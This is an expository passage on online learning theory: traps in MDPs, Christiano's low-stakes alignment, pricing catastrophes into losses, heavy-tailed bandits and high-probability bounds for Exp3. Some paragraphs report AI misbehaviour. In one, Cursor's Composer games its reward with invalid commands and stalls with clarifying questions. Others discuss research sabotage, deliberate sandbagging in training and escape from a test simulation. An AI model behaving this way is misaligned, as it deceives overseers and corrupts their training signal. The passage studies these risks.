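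Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, greatly reduce the number of rounds a learner needs before it reaches the best possible rate of regret. For ten states, four actions and a span of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs about 4,000 rounds, while the only earlier algorithm that was both efficient and optimal needed about 10^52. They note that a learner without resets still needs a structural assumption, such as a communicating MDP, to have sublinear regret.

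### Measures that an agent in Hell can pass

Other guarantees apply to any MDP but use a different measure of success. Three such measures are common, and a learner that has already entered Hell does well on all of them.

The most familiar is episodic regret, for which theorists divide the run into episodes. Often the environment resets to the starting state after each episode, as a video game does. In Heaven or Hell with episodes of 100 rounds, a learner that makes the wrong first choice then adds 99 to its regret and chooses correctly in every later episode. But Kosoy points out that some theorists also use episodic regret when the environment does not reset. They compare the learner in each episode with a policy that is optimal in that episode and has copied the learner in all previous ones. If the learner entered Hell in the first episode, both it and the comparison policy are in Hell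 in every later episode, so its regret in those episodes is zero.

Another measure, γ-regret, compares the learner in each round with the best policy from the state the learner has reached, where γ is the discount factor. In Hell the best policy earns nothing and the learner matches it, so only the first round has any regret, and the total is γ, which is less than 1. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that this may appear to be a weaker notion, but they value it because it allows sublinear bounds without structural assumptions. They also show that in weakly communicating MDPs a bound on γ-regret yields an optimal bound on ordinary regret, so γ-regret is a good tool where there are no traps. Jaksch and colleagues had warned in 2010 that the two notions can differ a great deal. In their example, a learner that cares only about the next reward can have zero regret along its own path without ever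 moving to the states with large rewards.

Asymptotic optimality is the third. In Hell, the best achievable value and the learner's value are both 0, so the gap between them is zero from the second round on. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally".

| Measure | What the learner competes with | Result for a learner that goes to Hell in the first of a million rounds |
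|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | The best policy from the start | 999,999 |
| Episodic regret, 100 rounds per episode | The best policy in this episode, after the learner's own past | 99 |
| γ-regret, γ = 0.99 | The best policy from the learner's current state | 0.99 |
| Asymptotic optimality | The best achievable value from the learner's current position | Gap of 0 from the second round on |

These measures are reasonable when the learner can be reset, as in games and simulators, or when somebody else put it in its current state. But it is a mistake to take a bound on one of these measures as evidence that the learner is safe to run once in the world, with no way to start again. Kosoy's examples of such uses are operating an expensive, breakable machine such as a spaceship, and surgery or rescue work, where no simulation captures everything that can go wrong.

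### Multichain MDPs without a mentor

Wang and Si (2026) address multichain MDPs more directly and still find that linear regret can be unavoidable. Their paper, *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, studies a controller that has a set of possible models of the world and wants the best guaranteed long-run reward across all of them. They prove that any learner with sublinear regret on every model in the set achieves this. They then construct a set on which every policy has linear regret, using states that the controller cannot leave and that give a reward of 1 or 0. Sublinear regret is possible again if every model is weakly communicating.

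Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, drop regret as a criterion and require only that the learner end up with a good policy. They argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem. One example is a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb back up. Their algorithm starts from the transition graph, which lists the possible next states after each action but not their probabilities. It uses the graph to find the regions in which a learner could remain indefinitely. It then learns the best long-run reward within each region and, at the same time, whether to stay for that reward or leave through one of the region's exits. With probability 1, the resulting policy is optimal from every state after some finite time.

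This doesn't contradict the proof above, because the guarantee covers the algorithm's final policy and not the reward lost during learning. The algorithm needs data from every relevant region. Yu and Heidt note that a single run may not provide this data, so it may have to come from a simulator or several runs. In Heaven or Hell, some run, simulated or real, has to visit Hell.

The graph shows which actions cannot be undone, so a learner that has it can explore freely inside a region and postpone the irreversible choices. But it doesn't show the rewards that follow those choices. The two worlds in the stay-or-leave example can have the same graph and differ only in the reward in the far state, so the lower bound of (T − 1)/4 on regret holds even for a learner that knows the whole graph.

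The learner needs a way to know where an irreversible action leads without taking it. Kosoy argues that people usually have this knowledge, since they already know enough to avoid the traps in any task a person can accomplish. The difficulty is getting it into the algorithm, either through a formal specification or by keeping a person involved while the algorithm learns.

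## Relying on average regret when single decisions matter little

Many learners never face a decision that could ruin everything that follows. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe one such learner in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the feature of the Cursor code editor that predicts a programmer's next action. It handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0, so a suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. After online training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

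A bad code suggestion distracts a programmer for a moment. It makes little difference whether the bad ones come early, late or in a row, so average regret measures about the right thing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, generalised this argument in 2021 under the name "low-stakes alignment". He calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. A situation is low-stakes if people don't care much about any small number of the system's decisions, only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This excludes situations where the system could corrupt its own training, or seize resources from people, before the next retraining.

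### The formal version

Christiano's version has two parameters besides the number of decisions, T. One is ρ (rho), the largest difference in utility that a single decision can make. The other is k, the delay before retraining, meaning the system can learn from everything up to decision t before making decision t + k. The target is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned system would have achieved. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and calls a setting low-stakes when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake.

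The definition of ρ covers lasting damage. Let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if the earlier decisions stay as they were, the system outputs y at decision t, and an aligned system makes every later decision. Then ρ is the most that U_t(y) can vary with y. If an output does harm that even an aligned successor could not repair, all of that harm is counted in the effect of that one decision.

### Adding up the harm one decision at a time

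Let y_t be the system's actual output and y*_t the output an aligned system would give in the same situation. The utility is U₁(y*₁) if an aligned system makes every decision and U_T(y_T) if the actual system does. In the intermediate cases, the actual system makes the first few decisions and an aligned system makes the rest.

Each mixed history has two descriptions. "The actual system makes decision t and an aligned system makes the rest" is the same history as "the actual system has made t decisions, and an aligned system makes decision t + 1 and the rest". So in expectation

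U_(t+1)(y*_(t+1)) = U_t(y_t)

and when the differences between aligned and actual outputs are added up, everything in the middle cancels:

U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T) = [U₁(y*₁) − U₁(y₁)] + [U₂(y*₂) − U₂(y₂)] + … + [U_T(y*_T) − U_T(y_T)]

Suppose a system makes three decisions where an aligned system would achieve a utility of 100. It makes the first decision well, so the utility stays at 100. Its second decision does 3 units of lasting damage, which lowers the utility to 97, and its third does 1 unit, which lowers it to 96. The shortfall is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.

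The right-hand side is an ordinary regret, in which the learner and the comparator face the same situation in each round and the loss is at most ρ. If the losses are convex (explained below) and the learner trains on accurate estimates of U_t, standard online algorithms keep the sum within order ρ√T, and the delay multiplies this bound by k. Each term already includes the later consequences of its decision, so the regret accounts for lasting damage and equals the true shortfall.

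This is consistent with the impossibility proof for traps. In Heaven or Hell over a million rounds, the wrong first choice lowers total reward by 999,999, so ρ is 999,999 and the bound is about a billion, which is about a thousand times the most the learner could lose.

Christiano notes that nobody can compute U_t exactly, since the effects of a decision may not be visible for years, so the realistic goal is to match an aligned system in expectation, given what people can judge at the time. He also notes that the comparator changes as the system improves, while standard bounds use a fixed one. He expects similar methods to cover a changing comparator. He would also accept a bound against the most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he thinks that is harder to get.

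### What the bound is worth

Suppose a learner makes T = 100 million decisions with one unit at stake in each, for a total of 100 million units. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, the bound is 1 × 1,000 × √T = 1 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million, a tenth of the total. (Constant factors are ignored throughout.) If one bad decision can lose 1,000 units while the total stays the same, the bound is 100 times the total and gives no useful guarantee.

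| Most that one decision can cost (ρ) | Delay (k) | Bound on the shortfall | Compared with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 million | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 million | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 billion | 100 times |

Faster retraining can therefore compensate for higher stakes. A longer run helps too, because the shortfall grows more slowly than the total. With ρ and k both at 1,000, the bound drops to a tenth of the total after 100 trillion decisions. But if one decision can destroy the whole total, no run is long enough, because ρ then equals the total and the bound is at least that large.

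The factor k is probably larger than it needs to be. According to *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), Weinberger and Ordentlich were the first to analyze a fixed delay, and they found that regret grows by a factor equal to the delay. Learners with √T regret can do better if k copies of the learner take turns, each making every k-th decision, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. Each copy has regret of order ρ√(T/k), so the k copies together have regret of order ρ√(kT). In the example with ρ = 1 and k = 1,000, that is about 316,000, or 0.3% of the total instead of 10%.

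The difference is large at real scales. The Cursor feature takes 1.5 to 2 hours to put a new version in front of users and collect the data for the next step, and 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time. Over a year at 400 million requests a day, with ρ = 1, Christiano's formula gives a bound at least 65 times the total number of requests, while the formula with √k gives about 1.5% of that total.

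By the same argument, changes in the inputs do little harm at low stakes. A model trained only once can keep failing indefinitely after such a change, whereas online training turns the failures into training data. If every decision after a sudden change is wrong until the next retraining, the loss is at most ρk, or 1,000 units in the example. The bound of 10 million allows 10,000 such changes, provided one retraining is enough to adapt to each. Nobody has to foresee the changes, because the regret bound does not require the inputs to follow a fixed distribution.

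Christiano does not expect advanced AI to stay within these limits. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he described a system that performs well but starts killing everyone in one of every quadrillion decisions. Its average performance would not reveal this failure. Christiano works on the low-stakes case because it is a well-defined part of a larger problem. The low-stakes assumption is about the world the algorithm operates in, so a researcher cannot use it to assume that part of the algorithm works.

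### Neural networks are not convex

A loss is convex if it is bowl-shaped as a function of the learner's adjustable parameters, so that moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The √T regret bound for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, assumes a convex loss. But the loss of a neural network has many hills and valleys, and training may stop in a valley where the loss is still high.

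Christiano replies that poor optimisation hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so regret should be measured against the best model that training can find. In any case, a satisfactory alignment method has to include an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He calls this argument heuristic and says he would revise it if experimental results contradicted it.

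The obstacle is mainly computational. Hedge does not need convexity, because it only keeps a weight for each rule, and in principle the rules could be all the networks of a given size. For networks with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, ln N is about 11 billion, so Hedge's bound would become meaningful after about 5.5 billion rounds, but no computer could store a weight for each network.

The reply does weaken the guarantee, because matching the best model that training can find is of little use if the people who did the job before were better than any such model.

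### Harm in many small steps

Christiano accepts that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. No single decision matters much there, but things can still gradually get worse if people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing.

By the telescoping sum, if 100 decisions together cause a disaster, at least one of them must account for at least a hundredth of the harm. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on Christiano's idea, discusses how to classify a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, each harmless until all are met. Under Christiano's definition, the answer depends on what an aligned system could do after the first 99. If it could stop there, the first 99 decisions do no harm and the hundredth accounts for all of it, so the situation is high-stakes.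 If someone else might meet the remaining preconditions, each earlier step already raises the risk of catastrophe, and a perfect reward would penalise it.

Training does not remove errors that an imperfect reward does not penalize. Buhl and colleagues add a term for these errors, which makes the bound ρk√T + ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of decisions that remain wrong even after successful training. The new term is linear in T, so its average per decision does not shrink as the run gets longer. With ε′ = 1% and ρ = 1, it adds 1 million units over 100 million decisions, or 0.01 units per decision.

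Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. Training at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward, as a company can when the stakes are low. If its monitoring had missed them, more retraining would only have reinforced them.

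Errors that the reward misses may also be coordinated. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre and is reset after each run of about 12 hours. They assume the worst about every error and ask whether one run could contain enough bad actions to sabotage the research. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% are bad, the run contains about ten bad actions, which is safe only if sabotage takes many more. This calculation doesn't hold if errors can build up across runs. Buhl and colleagues judge their overall argument not yet strong, partly because nobody knows how to rule out that a model deliberately avoids exploring some strategies during training.

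### Forgetting rare dangers

An online learner that stops making an error also stops seeing examples of it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that a neural network can then forget the danger and return to it. The paper studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. A DQN trains on a store of recent experience. Once it learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of that catastrophe drop out of the store, and even a large penalty stops having an effect. The paper compares this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians now and then to remember that it shouldn't.

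Their simplest test, Adventure Seeker, places a player on a hill with positions from 0 to 1. Each step moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward is the player's position, but going past either end is fatal. The best policy is to climb to some threshold and turn back. A DQN learns this quickly, but with further training it ends up always moving right. In Cart-Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settles into a constant rate of catastrophes per turn, so its regret grows linearly. This is evidence against the assumption that training a network online will behave as the convex theory predicts.

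Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm saves the states just before it in a danger store and the earlier states in a safe store. It trains the fear network on equal numbers of states from each store and never discards the danger states, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The algorithm then subtracts the estimated probability, multiplied by a constant called the fear factor λ, from the DQN's learning target.

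The penalty could make the learner too cautious, but Lipton and colleagues bound the resulting loss in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the best policy under an accurate penalty loses at most λε in average reward. With ε = 1%, that is 0.005 for λ = 0.5, the value in their Atari experiments, and 0.4 for λ = 40, the value in Adventure Seeker. The bound therefore guarantees a small loss under the larger penalty only if an optimal policy almost never enters danger states.

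In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps, but the fear network had to look about 20 steps ahead, because a warning five steps before the fall came too late. Results were more mixed on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. Rewards rose in all three, but catastrophes became rarer in Asteroids and not in Seaquest, where the agents may have given up lives to score more points. In Freeway, a plain DQN never scored within the time limit, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned the game.

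Intrinsic fear stops a learner from repeating catastrophes, but its fear network needs examples of catastrophes to learn from. This works in a video game, which restarts after each death, but not against a trap, which the learner cannot escape after entering it once.

Forgetting is still a problem for newer systems, although recent work mostly concerns the loss of whole skills. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. After the first switch, two of the three algorithms rapidly lost the ability to park perpendicularly while learning to park diagonally. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) reports many of the same problems within a single task, and proposes a change to the network's units that makes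 it more resistant to forgetting. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether forgetting comes partly from poorly organised internal representations, in which case it might not be inherent in gradient training.

Some of the loss may also be reversible. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites evidence that a model can retain an ability it seems to have lost, and that brief training on a few old examples can bring it back. This suggests keeping a small store of past failures for retraining. Lipton and colleagues tried something similar by training the DQN more often on catastrophic states, but it did no better than the plain DQN. They concluded that the learner also has to recognise the states that lead up to a catastrophe.

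A learner can tolerate some forgetting when the stakes are low. If it repeats an old error once in every 10,000 decisions, it makes that error 10,000 times in 100 million decisions. Its regret is linear, but the errors lose only 0.01% of the total if each one loses one unit, compared with 10% if each one loses 1,000 units.

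## Pricing a catastrophe into the loss

A designer who cannot keep the stakes low can still put a price on a catastrophe. If an ordinary error loses at most 1 unit and a catastrophe loses B units, then every loss lies between 0 and B, and the guarantees of regret theory apply again once the loss range is that wide. Insurers treat house fires in much the same way. (Some people deny that a catastrophe has any finite price.)

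### What a high price does to Hedge

Hedge's regret bound grows in proportion to B, the largest possible loss in a round. With ten rules and a catastrophe assigned a loss of one million, the bound is about 1.07 billion over a million rounds, or 1,073 units a round. It falls below one unit a round only when the number of rounds exceeds B² × (ln N)/2, where N is the number of rules. That is about 1.15 trillion rounds, or nearly eight years at 400 million decisions a day. Because B is squared, a loss ten times as large requires a hundred times as many rounds.

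Because the learning rate also shrinks by a factor of B, a rule that loses 1 unit in every one of a million rounds ends up with 99.6% of the weight of a rule that never loses anything, so the learner chooses the two almost equally often. A catastrophe lowers a rule's weight by only 0.4%. In Hedge's worst case, every rule can cause a catastrophe in every round, so a single catastrophe is weak evidence against a rule.

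If the learner knows that the best rule will lose at most L, Freund and Schapire's regret bound improves to √(2BL ln N) + B ln N. When L is 0.05 units a round, this bound falls below one unit a round after about 3.2 million rounds instead of 1.15 trillion. But the second term does not depend on the length of the run, and with ten rules it equals the loss from 2.3 catastrophes. That may be acceptable to an insurer with many houses on its books, but not to someone who could not recover from a single fire.

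### When nobody knows the ceiling

All this assumes the designer knows B in advance. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Scale-Free Online Learning*, point out that if an algorithm commits to a value of B, an adversary can make its regret arbitrarily large by exceeding it. Setting B far too high is safe but wasteful, as the figures above show. They propose scale-free algorithms, which make the same decisions if every loss is multiplied by the same positive constant. Such an algorithm cannot rely on a preset B, and its regret scales with the largest loss that occurs.

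The simplest way to adapt is to guess the ceiling and restart with a doubled guess whenever a loss exceeds it. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, note that this raises the regret bound by only a constant factor. They also give a version of Hedge that needs no restarts, because it lowers its learning rate as it observes larger losses. Its regret is at most

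4√(V ln N) + 4E ln N + 6E

where E is the largest gap between the best and worst rule in any one round, and V adds up, over all rounds, the variance of the loss under the learner's own probabilities. If no loss exceeds 1 in a million rounds with ten rules, V is at most 250,000 and the bound is about 3,050. That is three times Hedge's 1,073, but the learner did not have to be told the ceiling. If exactly one loss of a million occurs, the bound rises to about 18 million, a sixtieth of what Hedge guarantees with the ceiling set at a million from the start. The learner's guarantee therefore worsens only for catastrophes that happen.

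Suppose the ten rules have done equally well until one of them causes a loss of a million. The same adaptation then cuts the learning rate to about one in a million, so the rule responsible keeps 39% of the weight of each of the others. Unless that rule causes another catastrophe, the learner goes on choosing it in about 4% of rounds, compared with 10% before. Ordinary errors also have very little effect on the weights from then on, since a rule has to fall about a million units behind another to lose as much weight.

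No algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid the first big loss. Orabona and Pál prove that for any algorithm and any list of loss sizes, some sequence of losses with those sizes forces a regret of at least a constant times the square root of the sum of the squared sizes. For a learner choosing among rules that can produce gains as well as losses, the constant is about 0.7. If every size is zero except for a single one million, the forced regret is therefore at least about 707,000. This holds even if the learner knows the size and date of the disaster beforehand, because it does not know which rule the disaster will strike.

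Under bandit feedback, an outlier can weaken the guarantee more. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Improved Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits with Unbounded Losses*, observe that under worst-case scale-free bounds, a single outlier can add regret of order √(nT) times its size, where n is the number of actions. With ten actions and a million rounds, that is about 3,200 times the outlier's size. When losses can be large but gains cannot, their algorithm has a bound that depends on the size of the losses in each round, and the same outlier adds only about 3.2 times its size (ignoring constants and logarithms).

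Large hidden gains are harder for a learner than large hidden losses. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, study rewards drawn from fixed distributions with a finite but unknown range. Suppose an action looks worse than the best one by 1 unit per use, but also pays an extra 20,000 units once in 10,000 uses on average. It is then better by 1 unit per use on average, yet a learner that has tried it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never having seen the extra payment. To guard against this, the learner has to keep trying actions that look inferior. When the range is known, a single algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in the worst case and ln T on any fixed problem. Hadiji and Stoltz prove that when the range is unknown, a learner that keeps the √T guarantee has regret of at least order √T on every problem with an inferior action.

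Their difficulty comes mainly from not knowing the highest possible reward. If that is known, regret of order ln T is possible even when losses have no limit. This result is less reassuring about catastrophes than it sounds, because the learner keeps using an action that looks good, eventually meets its rare disasters, and learns from them.

### Losses with no ceiling at all

Some losses, such as those on financial markets, have no natural maximum, so theorists instead assume a limit on how common extreme values are. The standard condition is that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most some number u, where X is the loss or reward and ε lies between 0 and 1. When ε = 1, this implies that the variance is finite. Smaller values of ε allow heavier tails, meaning more frequent extremes.

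The assumption already limits the probability of a loss of size B or more to at most u/B^(1+ε), which is much of what a safety engineer would want to find out. With ε = 1 and u = 1, a loss of a million or more can happen at most once in a trillion rounds on average. Someone who thinks it could happen once in 10,000 rounds would need, with the same ε, to set u to at least 100 million.

Given this condition, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, show that a finite variance is enough for regret of the same order as with well-behaved rewards. One extreme value can dominate an ordinary average, so their algorithm uses a more robust estimate. The simplest is a truncated average, which counts any observation above a threshold as zero. The threshold rises with the number of observations, so the estimate becomes accurate in the long run.

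The truncated average can take a very long time to register a catastrophe. Suppose an action causes a loss of one million once in 10,000 uses, so its true average loss is 100 per use, and the learner has the correct u of 100 million. At round one million, the truncated average leaves out any loss of that size from the action's first 276,000 uses, so about 28 catastrophes can happen before the estimate registers one. Leaving them out is statistically sound, because a few extreme values are weak evidence about the average when losses are this noisy, but a person who had seen the first catastrophe would probably have stopped using the action.

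The learner also has to know ε and u. Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, stress that these are the hardest quantities to infer from limited data because they describe the frequency and size of rare events, and work out how much regret rises when the learner doesn't know them. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, show that there is no penalty for not knowing ε and u if the learner sees the loss of every rule. The table gives the growth rates for a million rounds with u = 1, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

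| ε | Bandit feedback, ε and u known, or all losses visible | Bandit feedback, ε and u unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.1 | 285,000 | 433,000 |

As ε approaches 0, both rates approach a million, which is linear regret. Genalti and Metelli's algorithm has sublinear regret for each fixed ε, but they prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret uniformly over all ε between 0 and 1. So if a learner makes no assumption about how heavy the tail is, no fixed number of rounds is guaranteed to make its average regret small.

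Another option is to accept slightly more regret. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, explain that regret of order ln T is impossible when the class of possible distributions is too rich, because moving a tiny amount of probability to a large enough reward can make any action the best. Their algorithm needs no advance knowledge of the scale of rewards, and its regret grows only a little faster than ln T, provided that the tails are light. To achieve this, it must try every action, even one known to be ruinous, a minimum number of times that keeps growing as the run continues.

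The recent work on visible losses relies even more on ignoring extremes. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) examines the terms in earlier bounds that depend on the largest loss, such as those containing E above, which researchers had regarded as minor. Its example is a loss that is usually 0 but equals √n with probability 1/n, where n is the number of rules times the number of rounds, so its average square is 1. For ten rules and a million rounds, the expected largest loss is between about 1,600 and 3,200, while the supposedly dominant term is about 1,500. The paper's algorithms clip large losses and skip some updates, which removes the bound's dependence on the largest loss.

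Shibukawa and Ito found that this still isn't optimal when the variance is infinite. A rare spike drops out of the update but still inflates the algorithm's estimate of the scale, which makes later updates too cautious. They fix this by letting the scale grow in proportion to a large spike instead of its square. All of these guarantees concern expected regret, and the algorithms achieve them by not reacting strongly to a single extreme loss. This is sensible for share prices. If the extreme loss is a catastrophe, any reaction comes too late to prevent it, and a weak reaction is a mistake if similar ones may follow.

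### Capping the penalty and testing risky choices

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor had an idea for removing the loss assigned to a catastrophe from the bound. It adds rounds, absent from the standard theory, in which the learner can examine a choice without carrying it out, for example by simulating it or asking human overseers to evaluate it.

In the simplest model, the learner has a trial phase, where catastrophes do no harm, and must then commit to one action. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1 and has a probability C of causing a catastrophe. Its net payoff is the reward minus C/τ, where τ is the risk tolerance, perhaps 10^−20. A catastrophe therefore counts as a loss of 10^20 rounds' worth of reward. A standard algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to the square of the range of net payoffs, or about 10^40, mostly because dangerous situations rarely come up at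 random.

To fix this, the learner draws trial situations from its own guess about where the danger lies, and corrects for seeing them more often than it would in use. It also caps the penalty. Capping does not change which actions are good enough to choose, provided that some action carries no risk. That action has a payoff of at least 0, so any action with a penalty well above 1 is already ruled out, whether the penalty is 11 or 10^20. If the guess understates the danger of any situation by at most a factor of ten, a cap of about 11 is enough, and the factor of 10^40 in the number of trials falls to about 144.

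A second model drops the separate phases and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks in each round. The learner picks an action and then decides at random whether the round is a test or a deployment. In a test it observes the reward and the risk but earns nothing. In a deployment it receives the net payoff but observes nothing. Three settings control the process for a run of T rounds:

- The cap on the penalty is z = T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million rounds.
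- The learner tests every choice with a probability of at least T^(−1/6), here 10%.
- Riskier choices get more tests. The ideal probability of a test is C/(zτ), and it reaches 1 when the risk is zτ, here 10^−19.

The learner therefore never deploys a choice whose risk is 10^−19 or more. For every choice it deploys, the capped penalty equals the true one, so low regret on the capped problem implies low regret on the real one. The total risk over a million rounds is below 10^−13, so the learner is more likely to survive than in any row of the earlier table.

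The learner runs Exp3, the standard bandit version of Hedge, on the capped payoffs. The loss of 10^20 assigned to a catastrophe no longer appears in the regret bound, but the cap and the rarity of tests do. Each multiplies the usual √T by T^(1/6), so the bound grows as T^(5/6). The learner tests in at least a T^(−1/6) share of the T rounds, which is about T^(5/6) tests. That is 100,000 tests in a million rounds and 10 billion in a trillion.

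Sublinear regret is an achievement with such a large loss assigned to a catastrophe, though the bound is loose. With ten actions, the Exp3 term alone is about 1.4 million over a million rounds, more than the total available reward, and it falls below the available reward only after about six million rounds. A better analysis might reduce the rate to about T^(2/3).

The result depends mostly on its assumptions, one of which is that some action carries no risk in any round. Many AI systems can meet this condition by doing nothing, but a self-driving car on a motorway cannot.

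The learner also needs to estimate the danger of each choice before deciding whether to test it. The estimates must never be too low, or the learner will deploy choices it should have tested. They can be too high, but only by a constant factor in total, because otherwise the learner would spend nearly every round testing. Getting such estimates would probably take a lot of data from simulations or human judges. Each test also has to reveal the risk itself, not just whether a catastrophe happened, because a learner that could only count catastrophes would need around 10^20 tests of a choice to notice a risk of 10^−20.

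Finally, the tests must be harmless. This is plausible for a plan that overseers read and reject, or for a program that runs in a closed simulation. But if the AI system can escape the simulation, a catastrophic choice in a test can cause real harm, and the learner makes its riskiest choices in tests.

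## Bounding the chance of a bad run

The results on catastrophes that are assigned a numerical loss concern expected regret, an average over all the runs a learner might have. Other theorists object to relying on this average. A hospital that runs a clinical trial only once wants a guarantee that holds in nearly every run.

Two learners can have the same expected regret but different risks. Suppose both have an expected regret of 1,000 over a million rounds. One has a regret of 1,000 in every run. The other has no regret in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a regret of a million in the remaining one. A high-probability bound distinguishes them because it limits regret in all but a chosen fraction δ of runs. At δ = 0.05%, the first learner has a bound of 1,000, while the second has no bound below a million.

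A bound on expected regret implies a weak high-probability bound. If regret is never negative, then by Markov's inequality it exceeds 100 times its average in at most 1% of runs. For Hedge with ten rules and a million rounds, the expected bound is 1,073, so this gives a limit of about 107,000, but Hedge's regret is actually at most about 2,600 in 99% of runs. Hedge sees every rule's loss, so its weights don't depend on which rules it drew, and bad luck in the draws mostly averages out. Bad runs are a bigger problem with bandit feedback, where the learner's choices determine which losses it sees.

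### How Exp3 can write off the best action

Exp3, like Hedge, needs a loss for every action in every round, but it sees only the loss of the action it picked, so it estimates the losses. When it picks an action that had probability p, it records that action's loss divided by p, and it records 0 for every other action. An action with a 1% chance gets an estimate of a hundred times its loss when Exp3 picks it and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is right on average. But the estimates have very high variance when p is small. Lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) give this as the reason high-probability bounds are difficult for Exp3.

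Suppose Exp3 is choosing between two actions, A and B, and after a run of high losses for B, it picks B with probability one in a million. For the next 500,000 rounds, A loses 0 per round and B loses 1/2. For the 500,000 rounds after that, A loses 1 per round and B loses 0. B is the better action over these million rounds, with a total loss of 250,000 against 500,000 for A.

In about 61% of runs, Exp3 never picks B in the first half, so B's estimated loss does not change. When A turns bad, Exp3 takes about 17,000 rounds to switch to B, loses about 17,000 in total, and has a regret of about −233,000. In the other 39%, Exp3 picks B once, which adds 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 to B's estimated loss. A's estimated loss cannot catch up in the time left, so Exp3 stays with A to the end and has a regret of 250,000. The average regret over all runs is about −43,000, which looks excellent even though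 more than a third of runs end with a large regret.

The variance of Exp3's regret can in fact grow in proportion to T², which is as bad as it can be when losses are bounded. Its expected guarantee, about 6,800 for ten actions and a million rounds, is still correct. (Strictly, it limits "pseudo-regret", which averages the losses over runs before choosing the best action.)

### Exp3.P and Exp3-IX

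The first repair, Exp3.P, keeps the learner from writing off an action it has hardly tried. It works with rewards instead of losses and makes two changes. In every round it adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, inversely proportional to the probability of picking that action, so a neglected action gradually looks better. It also picks completely at random in a small fraction of rounds, so that no probability gets too close to zero. For N actions, its regret is at most

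5.15 × √(TN ln(N/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The random picks are expensive when many actions are bad, since the learner has to keep taking them after it has found a good one. Theorists long believed that they were unavoidable.

Neu (2015) showed in *Explore no more* that they are not. The paper's algorithm, Exp3-IX, modifies Exp3 by dividing the loss by p + γ instead of p, where γ is half the learning rate. This makes the estimates slightly too low on average, but no estimate can exceed 1/γ. In the example with A and B, γ is about 0.0004. The unlucky pick of B adds about 1,200 to B's estimated loss instead of 500,000, and the learner switches to B soon after A turns bad. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes the change as "merely pretending to explore", because it biases the estimates, whereas Exp3.P biases the choice of action.

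The proof rests on a limit on how far the estimates can overshoot. For any one action, let D be its estimated total loss minus its true total loss. The quantity e^(2γD) starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's estimated loss exceeds its true loss by more than ln(N/δ)/(2γ). In the example this is about 6,400 at δ = 1%, whereas Exp3 overshot by 250,000. The resulting regret bound is

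2√(2NT ln N) + (√(2NT / ln N) + 1) × ln(2/δ)

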